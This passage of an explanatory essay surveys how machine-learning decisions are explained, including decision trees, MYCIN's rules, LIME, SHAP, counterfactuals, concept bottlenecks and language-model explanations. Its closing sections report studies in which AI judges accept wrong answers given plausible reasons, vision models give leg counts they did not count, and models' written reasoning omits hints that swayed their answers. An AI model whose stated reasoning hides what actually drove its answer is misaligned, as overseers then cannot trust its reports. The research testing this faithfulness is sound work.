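Their experiments support this. They trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI. Interpretable AI is a commercial tool for building trees that people can understand, and they limited its trees to six questions per path. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees were redundant, compared with 46.9 per cent in the ITI trees. In the Interpretable AI tree for a lending dataset, 73 per cent of the 23 paths were redundant, and these paths covered 80 per cent of all possible inputs. The 80 per cent counts every combination of values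 equally, including combinations that no real applicant has, so it is not the share of applicants affected. In a tree for recognising handwritten digits, none of the 61 paths was redundant.

Trees that experts have chosen as good examples also have this problem. Izza and colleagues list 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and each has at least one redundant path. Eight of them have the same shape as the tree with wings and legs, which has three paths, one of them redundant. The list is not a random sample, so it can't show how common redundancy is in published trees.

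Making trees as small as possible does not solve this problem either. The programs OSDT and GOSDT search for the best tree while penalising size, and their developers include Cynthia Rudin, a leading advocate of interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. In the four trees from these programs that the researchers examined, between 55 and 75 per cent of paths contained redundant conditions. The worst path in a tree for tic-tac-toe listed five squares when two were enough.

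A computer can remove the redundancy quickly. The method drops one condition on the path at a time and restores it only if the remaining conditions allow a path to a different class. For the wingless beetle, dropping "no wings" leaves only "six legs", which still rules out the single path to "spider" because that path requires eight legs. Dropping "six legs" as well would allow that path, so "six legs" has to stay. Processing a whole tree took 0.06 seconds on average for Interpretable AI's trees and 0.29 seconds for ITI's.

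This result shows both the value and the limits of transparency. The researchers equate interpretability with short explanations, but anyone who sees the whole tree that tests for wings and legs can spot the redundant condition without a computer. Removing redundant conditions from a path also requires the tree, so access to the model makes a correct answer possible. However, a person who has only the path, which is all that a rejected applicant is likely to receive, cannot tell which conditions mattered.

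Removing unnecessary features from a path can also produce more than one explanation. In one of the larger trees, a path of ten tests had 39 different minimal sets of features. Each set is a correct explanation in that it guarantees the result, but someone still has to choose which one to give.

The method can also keep conditions that a person would leave out. For the spider, it keeps both "no wings" and "eight legs", because the tree would label a winged animal with eight legs differently. One version of the method accepts background facts, such as that no winged animal has eight legs. With that fact, eight legs are enough to explain the label, which is the answer in Miller's dialogue. But the fact comes from knowledge about animals, not from the tree.

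### How hard it is to compute an answer

If a reader can't see the reason for a decision in a model, a computer might be able to find it. How much work that takes depends on both the model and the question. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares linear models, decision trees and neural networks on four questions about a single decision. It assumes two classes and features with two possible values.

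In the table, "easy" means that some method always finds the answer in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no such method exists unless widely held assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, are false. The names in brackets are standard classes of hard problems.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to alter the decision? | easy | easy | hard (NP-complete) |
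| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision? | easy | hard (NP-complete) | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Does a given set of features guarantee the decision? | easy | easy | hard (coNP-complete) |
| If some features are fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a positive decision? | hard (#P-complete) | easy | hard (#P-complete) |

The first three questions are easy to answer for a linear model because a computer can rank the features by their contributions. To find the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision, it adds features in order, starting with the largest contribution, until the remaining ones could not reverse the result. In the spider rule, it would add legs (1.0) and then eyes (0.75), after which wings (0.5) could not change the label. This method fails for a neural network, where the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

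For trees, the quick repair described above finds a minimal set, meaning one from which nothing more can be removed. Another minimal set may be smaller, and the second row is about the hard problem of finding the smallest one.

The results broadly support the common view that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. They don't support a general ranking of linear models against trees, because linear models do better on the second question and trees do better on the fourth. On the fourth question, a computer can still efficiently approximate the count for a linear model, but not for a network. Barceló and colleagues also show, under further assumptions, that the first question is harder for deeper networks, such as one with 36 layers compared with one with 6.

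The third row matters most for accountability. Suppose a company tells a regulator that three facts about an applicant guaranteed the refusal. The regulator's computer can check this claim quickly if the model is a tree, but it may be unable to if the model is a large neural network, even with every weight, because no known method is sure to finish in a reasonable time.

These results concern the worst case, and many real models may be much easier to analyse. The researchers also stress that their formal definition leaves out human understanding, so they do not measure it. They do show that answering a why-question about a large network requires computation beyond reading its weights, and that this computation is sometimes not feasible.

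### What MYCIN's printed rules left out

One might expect rules written by people, unlike weights and trees produced by training, to be self-explanatory. Researchers at Stanford tested this in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections. It used several hundred if-then rules that the team had written with medical experts in terms doctors knew.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how MYCIN answered questions. When MYCIN asked for information, the user could type WHY, and it would print an English version of the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again printed the rule that had led the program to try the first one. Typing HOW printed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. The approach rested on the assumption that if a rule adequately showed why the program had done something, printing the rule was enough to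 explain it.

One MYCIN consultation included the question of whether a patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. Entering WHY repeatedly brought up a rule about corticosteroids. For a patient with bacterial meningitis and only circumstantial evidence about its cause, the rule counted steroid treatment as evidence for *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.4, and for two other kinds of bacteria. The printout accurately showed the rule the program was using, but a doctor could not learn from MYCIN what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection, but MYCIN contained no record of this.

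William Clancey, a member of the team, ran into the problem when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The missing reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Without knowing this, a doctor has no basis for making an exception when a dangerous infection matters more than stained teeth.

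The printed rules also contained conditions that were not medical reasons. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule that applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule checks age first to spare the user a pointless question, because its writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. In print, the age condition looks like medical evidence, much as "no wings" looks like a reason in the beetle's path. The order of the questions could be equally uninformative. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because somebody had entered that rule earlier.

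Clancey found that doctors very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. Explanations also had no obvious stopping point, because a full account of the tetracycline rule soon leads into the chemistry of how the drug binds. He concluded, as Miller later did, that a satisfying explanation has to connect with something the listener already knows.

Clancey then wrote a program to explain MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. Its explanations left out conditions such as the age check and related the remaining evidence to the stages of an infection. For a rule about alcoholism, for instance, the program printed that drinking allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs. It could do this because Clancey had given it knowledge about infections and the purpose of each condition, which the original rules did not contain.

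Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" interchangeably, but Bovens treats them as separate duties in his definition of accountability. MYCIN could largely explain its advice, because its printouts showed which rules had led to it, but it could not justify the rules. Publishing all of them would not have helped, because their justification was never in the program.

In his 1993 notes, Clancey no longer treats justification as objective proof that a rule is correct. He compares it to the record designers keep of why they replaced an earlier version and what had gone wrong with it. He also writes that whether a design is a "glass box" depends on how it fits the practices of the people who use it, not just on the system itself.

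## How can a program produce an explanation that a person can use?

A second program can use a classifier to work out why it made a decision, which the classifier's weights and rules don't explain by themselves. Most such programs produce post-hoc explanations, meaning that they explain the decisions of a classifier that has already been built. Some only need to run the classifier on new inputs, while others also need its weights. Developers can instead build the classifier around concepts that people already use, so that counting legs, for example, is a step in its own computation.

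### Fitting a simple model around one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated classifier with a linear model that only has to be right near one input. For a photograph, LIME first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes thousands of copies with random patches greyed out and runs the classifier on each copy. Then it looks for the linear model g that minimises

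Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is one of the altered copies, f(z) is the classifier's output for it, and g(z) is the linear model's prediction of that output. The factor π(z) shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original photograph, so errors on the most similar copies count most. Limiting the number of patches, to ten for example, keeps the explanation short.

For a picture of a spider, LIME might highlight the patches that contain the legs. This shows where the evidence is, but not whether the classifier responded to the number of legs, their thinness or their hairs. LIME also compares the photograph with partly grey versions of it, not with a picture of a beetle. Because it explains each class separately, its usual output explains why the classifier chose "spider", but not why it chose "spider" rather than "beetle".

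When the features have names, LIME's explanation depends on which output it approximates. The earlier rule adds up contributions from legs, wings and eyes. If each feature can have either the spider's value or the beetle's, and all eight combinations count equally, the best-fitting linear model of the score has weights of 2.0 for legs, 1.5 for eyes and 1.0 for wings. The best-fitting linear model of the label, with 1 for "spider" and 0 for "beetle", has a weight of 0.5 for each feature. Only the second model shows that the rule works as a majority vote.

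A person can sometimes spot a bad classifier just by seeing which parts of the input it relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94 per cent accurate on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. They also deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then classified a husky in snow as a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow.

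In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a decision by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain a decision by a large image network. Newer hardware is faster, but LIME still has to run the classifier thousands of times for each explanation.

The method cannot explain some decisions well. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches explains the label, because the tone covers the whole image. If the classifier's output changes in a very non-linear way even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well. Because the method alters the copies at random, two runs on the same photograph can highlight different patches. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined the sources of this uncertainty and warned users not to overlook them.

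### Sharing out the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as players and the classifier's output as the winnings. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order to get its Shapley value.

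The rule's label makes a simple example. Start with the beetle's values and switch the features to the spider's values one by one. The first switch never changes the label, the second always does, and the third makes no further difference. Each feature comes second in two of the six possible orders, so legs, wings and eyes each have a Shapley value of one third. In general, with M features, the value of feature i is

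φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all of the following three properties. The numbers add up to the classifier's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number does not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's linear model of the label lacks the first property. For the spider, its three weights of 0.5 and its constant of −0.25 add up to 1.25, but the classifier's output is 1. LIME produces Shapley values only with a particular choice of π(z), which its inventors did not use.

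The theorem does not determine what to put in place of an absent feature. SHAP uses an average over background data, and the choice of data can change the result. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's value is its weight times the difference between the input and the average. For the spider, this gives:

| Background data | Legs | Wings | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of spiders and beetles | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
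| Equal numbers of spiders, beetles, bees and flies | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Both rows use the same classifier and the same spider, but eyes rank above wings in the first row and below them in the second. Bees have four wings, so adding them to the background data makes the spider's lack of wings more unusual. An organisation that reports Shapley values without naming the background data has not said what the input was compared with.

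Exact calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the number of sets doubles with every feature. A photograph with 100 patches has about 10³⁰ sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, which is why programs approximate it, often by assuming that the features are independent. A program that assumes this can combine eight legs with two wings, so its explanation depends partly on how the classifier treats animals that don't exist.

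Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. The objection applies better to LIME than to an exact Shapley calculation, in which every number comes from the classifier's own outputs. But a Shapley value is still an average over many hypothetical inputs, which a refused applicant would find hard to dispute.

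### Searching for the nearest different decision

A counterfactual explanation tells the person a specific change that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

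The search for such a change is similar to training. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights until the output is right. The search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input x until the output reaches a chosen target y′. It looks for the new input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a wrong output and the second penalises distance from the original input. The program repeats the search with a larger λ until the output is close enough to the target. Because one search can get stuck on a poor solution, the program also searches from several random starting points. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

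For the refused applicant in the earlier example, one such change is two missed payments instead of three. Another is an income of €62,500, which would also be just enough for approval and may be achievable for the applicant.

The rule for spiders and beetles is less helpful. The table gives the spider's score after some of its features change to the beetle's values.

| Features changed | Score | Label |
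|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | spider |
| Legs | 0.25 | spider |
| Eyes | 0.75 | spider |
| Wings | 1.25 | spider |
| Legs and eyes | −1.25 | beetle |
| Legs and wings | −0.75 | beetle |
| Eyes and wings | −0.25 | beetle |

Because the rule is a majority vote, changing one feature never produces a beetle, but changing any two does. Changing the eyes and wings is enough, even though legs have the largest Shapley value for the score. Someone who reads a ranking of features as a list of things to change will therefore be misled, even when the formula has only three terms.

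The answer also depends on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's typical spread, measured as the median distance of its values from their median, and adding up the results. In an equal mix of spiders and beetles, every animal is one leg, one wing and three eyes away from the median. Changing any one feature from the spider's value to the beetle's then counts as a distance of 2, so the three possible pairs of features tie at 4. If the search can use any whole numbers, it finds a closer animal with six legs, six eyes and no wings, which matches nothing in Miller's table.

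Impossible inputs also appeared in the researchers' own experiments. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned values such as −0.3 for race. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, it returned an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the distance they recommend, the search gave readable results. For example, one student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34.

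For both black students among the five examples, the counterfactual changed their race as well as their exam score, which shows that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, even though they came from the same network. A counterfactual gives only one way to change a decision, so an explanation that doesn't mention race is no evidence that race played no part.

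Useful counterfactuals are even harder to produce for photographs, because the smallest change that turns "spider" into "beetle" is usually a faint pattern spread over many pixels, which a person can barely see. Security researchers use almost the same search to fool classifiers. The pattern would accurately describe the network's behavior, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know how the animal's legs affected the classification. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must be a possible input as well as a close one, and that researchers need better ways to describe what real images look like before the method can be reliable for images.

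### Miller's definition of a contrastive explanation

A counterfactual search takes the foil as its target, but its formula doesn't represent what the questioner already knows. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives a formal definition that includes both. The definition uses a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with an equation for how the others determine it. In the arthropod example, the animal's type determines its legs, eyes, wings and so on, and these determine the label. This version of the program outputs "unknown" for any animal that matches no row of the table.

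The definition starts with causes of the actual label, which are facts that would have changed the label if they had been different. It then adds the corresponding values that would help to cause the foil. A contrastive cause pairs the two, drops everything they share, and keeps as many differences as possible. For "why a bee rather than a fly?" this leaves the stinger and the wings, as in the earlier comparison. Miller proves that changing all the differences at once produces the foil, so the full set of differences also works as a counterfactual. For example, a bee with no stinger and two wings matches the table's fly.

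The last step is to leave out of the explanation what the questioner already knows. The definition represents their knowledge as the set of situations they consider possible, and an explanation has to rule some of these out. Suppose a spider has lost a leg, the program answers "unknown", and someone asks why it did not answer "spider". If they already know about the eyes and the stinger, they need only the pair "seven legs rather than eight". None of the methods above adjusts its answer to what the listener knows.

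The definition also covers questions about two real cases, such as why the program called one image a spider but another a beetle. The cases can involve different versions of the program. For example, a borrower might ask why a lender refused their application this year after approving the same one last year. Because the inputs are identical, no list of features can explain the different decisions, so the explanation has to cite the change in the model.

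McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, show that Miller's definition inherits faults from an older account of explanation by Halpern and Pearl. In one example, either lightning or a dropped match would have started a forest fire. "Lightning" seems a good explanation, but the older account allows none for someone who knows nothing in advance. In a variant where the match also needs spilled benzine, "lightning and no match" counts as an explanation under that account, but "lightning" does not. A program that flags a payment when any one of several warning signs is present has the same structure as the fire, so these faults matter for classifiers. McAreavey and Liu repair the definition by basing it on either of two later accounts.

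A larger obstacle is that Miller assumes the explainer already knows the causal model. That model is easy to write down for a table of five features, but a network that takes pixels as input may not have a variable for the number of legs.

### Building the concepts into the classifier

A concept bottleneck model is meant to supply the missing variables. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) divides the classifier into two stages, written f(g(x)). The first stage, g, estimates a fixed list of human-chosen concepts from the image x. The second stage, f, predicts the class from these estimates alone. For arthropods, g could be a neural network that estimates legs, wings and eyes from a photograph, and f could be the three-term rule.

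Such a classifier could support much of Miller's dialogue. It can display its estimate of eight legs, and a person who sees that it counted a beetle's antennae as legs can enter six and check whether the label changes. The researchers call this an intervention. When they simulated an expert who corrected wrong concept estimates, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* compares three ways to train a model g, which predicts concepts from the input, and a model f, which predicts the class from those concepts. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g is trained first and f learns from its estimates. In joint training, both learn together to minimise the class error plus λ times the concept error. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the error rates were 24.0 per cent for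 independent, 24.3 for sequential and 19.9 for joint training, against 17.5 for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary one. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on the task, and perhaps on how completely the concepts describe it.

The main drawback is labelling, since someone has to record every concept for every training image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method that takes less work, in which a language model proposes the list of concepts and another network scores how well each one matches an image. Labels can also be wrong. The original annotations in the bird data were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts. If more than half of the crows had black wings, for example, all crows were labelled as having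 them. A program trained on arthropod labels of this kind would learn to report eight legs for the spider that had lost one, so its explanation would describe spiders in general rather than the animal in the picture.

### Information that leaks past the concepts

A concept bottleneck model's explanation is complete only if the second stage receives nothing but the concepts. But the first stage usually passes on a score, such as 0.93 for "has eight legs", instead of a plain yes. Suppose it learns to give 0.99 when there is a web in the background and 0.90 when there isn't. A person reads both as "eight legs", but the second stage can use the difference to detect the web. Researchers call this leakage. Formally, a concept leaks if its estimate carries more information about the class than its true value does.

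*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the models' concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* lists two remedies for leakage, training the stages separately and passing on only a yes or no for each concept. A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.05 for the basic design, 0.11 for a probabilistic variant and almost zero for a third type. The third type's score is so low because it predicts the class from the image and bypasses its concepts, so the concepts do not explain the label.

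*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because a list of concepts almost never covers everything relevant to the class. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a model with little leakage identified 48 per cent of the birds correctly. A model that also had 500 unnamed units reached 73 per cent, and it still used the 22 concepts sensibly. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models, about as many as in two training runs of the less leaky one.

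This is a good argument for the more accurate model but a weaker one for its explanations. The 25 extra percentage points presumably come from the unnamed units, so for about a quarter of the photographs the correct answer depended on something missing from the list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the less leaky model's explanations would be just as partial. That seems enough for a film recommendation, but a court would also want to know how much of the decision the named concepts account for.

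Leakage can also cause a correction to make the program's decision worse. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), in practice an intervention replaces the concept's score with a typical high or low value from the data. The rest of the model stays the same. For example, a lender's program might tend to read incomes on scanned forms as too low, and its unnamed units might have learned to compensate by raising the applicant's final score. If an employee corrects the income, those units still raise the final score, and the program may approve a loan it should refuse.

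Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting the two conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless leakage. They are most concerned about partial corrections, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and a person will check only a few. They propose penalising the model during training whenever correcting one more concept increases its error. Combined with Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, which minimises the error after all concepts are corrected, this penalty made harmful corrections much rarer and much less harmful without reducing accuracy.

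### Naming what an ordinary network has learned

Most networks have no bottleneck, so researchers also look for concepts in units that nobody labelled. To find a particular concept, they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the units' values whether the concept is present. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on their ordinary bird network. The probes recovered much of the information, but they got 9.3 per cent of the concepts wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 per cent for the bottleneck models. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept to choose a label.

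A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It is a second network that rewrites the values of a layer as a combination of a few patterns from a very large collection. If a is the list of unit values, h says how strongly each pattern is present and D says which units each pattern involves, training minimises

‖a − Dh‖² + λ × Σ|hᵢ|

The first term makes the patterns add up to the original values, and the second keeps most of the patterns switched off. This can separate concepts that share a unit, such as lipstick and wild boars in the earlier example. People or a language model then name each pattern from its strongest examples, as researchers do with single units.

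Espinosa Zarlenga compares interpretability research with concept bottlenecks. Both aim for a representation in which each concept has a known place, but interpretability researchers accept that other information will be mixed in and try to locate the concept anyway. When they find a suitable pattern in a language model, they can strengthen or weaken it to change the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Such a change is stronger evidence that they have named the pattern correctly than a set of matching examples.

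To explain a whole decision, researchers trace a circuit, a chain of patterns in successive layers where earlier patterns help activate later ones. For the spider, edges might activate a pattern for thin jointed limbs, which then activates the label. Researchers test each link by switching off one pattern and measuring the effect on the next. Tracing a circuit takes far more work than LIME or a counterfactual search, because researchers have to train the autoencoders, name the patterns and test the links before they can explain a single label.

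The names people give to patterns are the weakest part of the explanation. A pattern named "legs" might respond to any thin dark lines that spread out from a centre, including cracks in a window. The network may also not count legs at all. Many leg-like patterns in different parts of the image could each add a little to the score for "spider", in which case "lots of thin limbs" would be a more accurate explanation than "eight legs".

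Training can bring units closer to human concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units in an ordinary network and, during training, replaced their values with the true values of 22 bird concepts. Nothing in the training directly rewarded the units for matching the concepts. Afterwards, a unit's value was higher for a bird with its concept than for one without it about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the models trained on concept labels, the figure was about 94 per cent.

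### Explanations written by language models

All of these methods produce numbers, highlighted patches or short templates. A language model can write a paragraph in ordinary English and answer follow-up questions, which brings it closest to the dialogue Miller describes. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) treat explanation as an interactive process in which people want to adapt explanations to their needs and contest them, which is easier to do in a conversation than with a chart.

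The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the program picks one of the likely ones. The probability of a whole explanation is therefore

P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

A language model's explanation draws on information about the classifier only if the prompt contains it. Suppose the prompt contains only the photograph and the label "spider". The model will probably write that the animal has eight legs and no wings, because people describe spiders that way. It would write much the same if the classifier had relied on the web in the background. Leonelli makes the general point that language models are good at producing plausible text, which need not be correct.

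When the language model is itself the classifier, its written reasons can influence the label only if they come first, because the model computes the label from the preceding text. A test is needed to tell whether they actually do.

A more modest use of a language model is to put into words a reason that another method has found. For example, someone might tell the model that changing any two of the three features would have produced "beetle", and ask it to explain this to a ten-year-old in two sentences. The explanation can then be as accurate as the calculation, provided the model adds nothing of its own. A reader can check the sentences against the numbers, which would be impossible if the prompt contained no numbers.

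Leonelli proposes taking the decision away from the language model. In the design for benefit claims, a language model reads the documents and suggests values for variables such as income, residency and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with explicit probabilities that experts have set in advance, then calculates the result. If the suggested values contradict each other, the network sends a question back to the language model. Finally, a language model turns the recorded calculation into prose, and a claimant could dispute a particular variable or link in the calculation.

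This design comes with a worked scenario, but no one has tested it on claimants. Leonelli identifies the translation from documents into variables as its least certain part. If the language model misreads a payslip and the wrong income is consistent with everything else, the network will calculate correctly from a false figure, and the explanation will be wrong about the claimant even though it is clear and complete.

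## How can we tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a spider on its web "spider", and the explanation cites the animal's eight legs. A reader can confirm that the animal in the photograph has eight legs and that spiders do in general, but neither check shows whether the classifier relied on the legs. It may have relied on the web instead.

An explanation is plausible if it seems right to a person, and faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the decision. Suppose a classifier labels an image "spider" because there is a web in the background. The explanation "eight legs" would be plausible but unfaithful. "There is a web in the background" would be faithful, but most people would find it a poor reason, since a beetle caught in a web is still a beetle. The faithful explanation would be more useful to someone overseeing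 the classifier, who could then expect it to mislabel a beetle in a web as a spider.

Researchers who ask people to rate explanations are therefore measuring plausibility. Asking AI models instead doesn't solve the problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the models rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers presented without an explanation, but only 29.7 per cent of the same answers presented with a plain justification. They also wrongly rejected fewer correct answers, so the drop in overall accuracy, less than two percentage points, hid most of this effect.

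Arguments that used persuasion techniques, including threats, had about the same effect as plain justifications. Generic text with no information about the image had no such effect, so the content of the justification seems to matter. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given explanations. The experiment tested whether answers were true of the image, not whether explanations were true of a model. However, a judge that accepts wrong answers because they come with good reasons is unlikely to detect unfaithful explanations.

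### Legs that the models did not count

In Miller's dialogue, a person asks the program why it inferred eight legs, and the program replies that it counted them. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, could easily give the same reply. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models really count.

The researchers had one AI model list 100 well-known animals and another draw each animal from the side, then add one leg. After discarding unclear pictures, they had 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They saved each picture at three resolutions, which made 273 images, and asked five leading models of the time how many legs each animal had.

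The five models first answered questions about 66 unaltered images of animals, logos, flags and other familiar subjects, and got them all right. On the altered animals, their average accuracy was 1.01 per cent for birds and 2.50 per cent for mammals. GPT-4.1 did best, at 9.5 per cent across all the animals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got none right.

The models mostly answered from prior knowledge. Across the study's seven tasks, which also included altered logos and chessboards, 75.7 per cent of answers matched what would have been true of the familiar version. A simple probe trained on the output of the models' image-processing parts could tell the leg counts apart with 95.26 per cent accuracy. The models therefore had the information they needed to count the legs but did not use it. Telling them to rely only on the image made little difference.

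On an unaltered picture of a four-legged animal, a model that recalls "four legs" gives the same answer as one that counts the legs. Their answers differ only when the picture shows a different number of legs. A perfect score on unaltered pictures is therefore no evidence that the reply "I counted them" is true. Vo and colleagues asked models only for counts, but a model that gives a leg count as its reason for a label could be recalling that count in the same way.

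Newer models do better, although no one has published the same test for the strongest models of late 2026. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of images. Each pair had one normal image and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a spider with four legs. On multiple-choice questions, the models averaged 91.6 per cent on the normal images and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. In about three-quarters of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number.

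Bugs were the hardest of the 17 categories. The models were right about only 20 per cent of the altered bugs and gave the textbook number for 73 per cent. They were also much more likely to give the textbook number when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

These results are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the images differ and most questions in the earlier study were not multiple-choice. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning for the main test. Switching it on for four models raised their accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points. Warning the models that some images were altered raised it by 4.3 points.

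Training models on a specific subject also helps, but mainly with that subject. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two small models that scored zero on the 2025 animal pictures. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, they scored between 22 and 35 per cent. Their gains on other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

### Influences that written reasoning leaves out

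Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether the chain of thought includes everything that influenced the answer, researchers can add an influence of their own and check whether it appears there.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 on multiple-choice questions that contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a tag marking option B as verified or a remark that a user who is usually right believes the answer is B. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8 per cent). When the instructions told them to look for hints and report them, the models reported them in all 1,969 trials.

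The 20.7 per cent figure covers every trial, including those where the hint had no visible effect. Across all three sets of instructions, the models chose the hinted answer in only 1,281 of 5,788 trials. A model that answered correctly and ignored the tag may have had no influence to report, so the figure does not mean that the models hid the cause of their answer in the other four-fifths of trials.

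Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4 per cent of the replies under ordinary instructions were yes. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out, but acknowledges that the question may have prompted a yes. A model that rereads the conversation can also find a hint that played no part in its first answer.

The full acknowledgement of hints under explicit instructions is also less reassuring than it sounds. In a follow-up with more kinds of hint, the acknowledgement rate was between 85 and 90 per cent. When the questions contained no hints, models given the same instructions still appeared to report hints in 68.2 per cent of 220 trials. In another follow-up, the instructions reduced accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent and made the models more likely to follow the hints.

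Some of the false reports may be scoring errors. A program searched the answers for words such as "hint" and "notice", and nobody checked its results by hand. The program would count the sentence "I notice no hints" as a report of a hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) counted only trials where the hint had changed the answer, which is a better measure of faithfulness. Twelve models with public weights answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and a hint changed the answer 10,276 times. The share of these cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young's study extends earlier work by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young also found that a model's family and training predicted faithfulness better than its size did.

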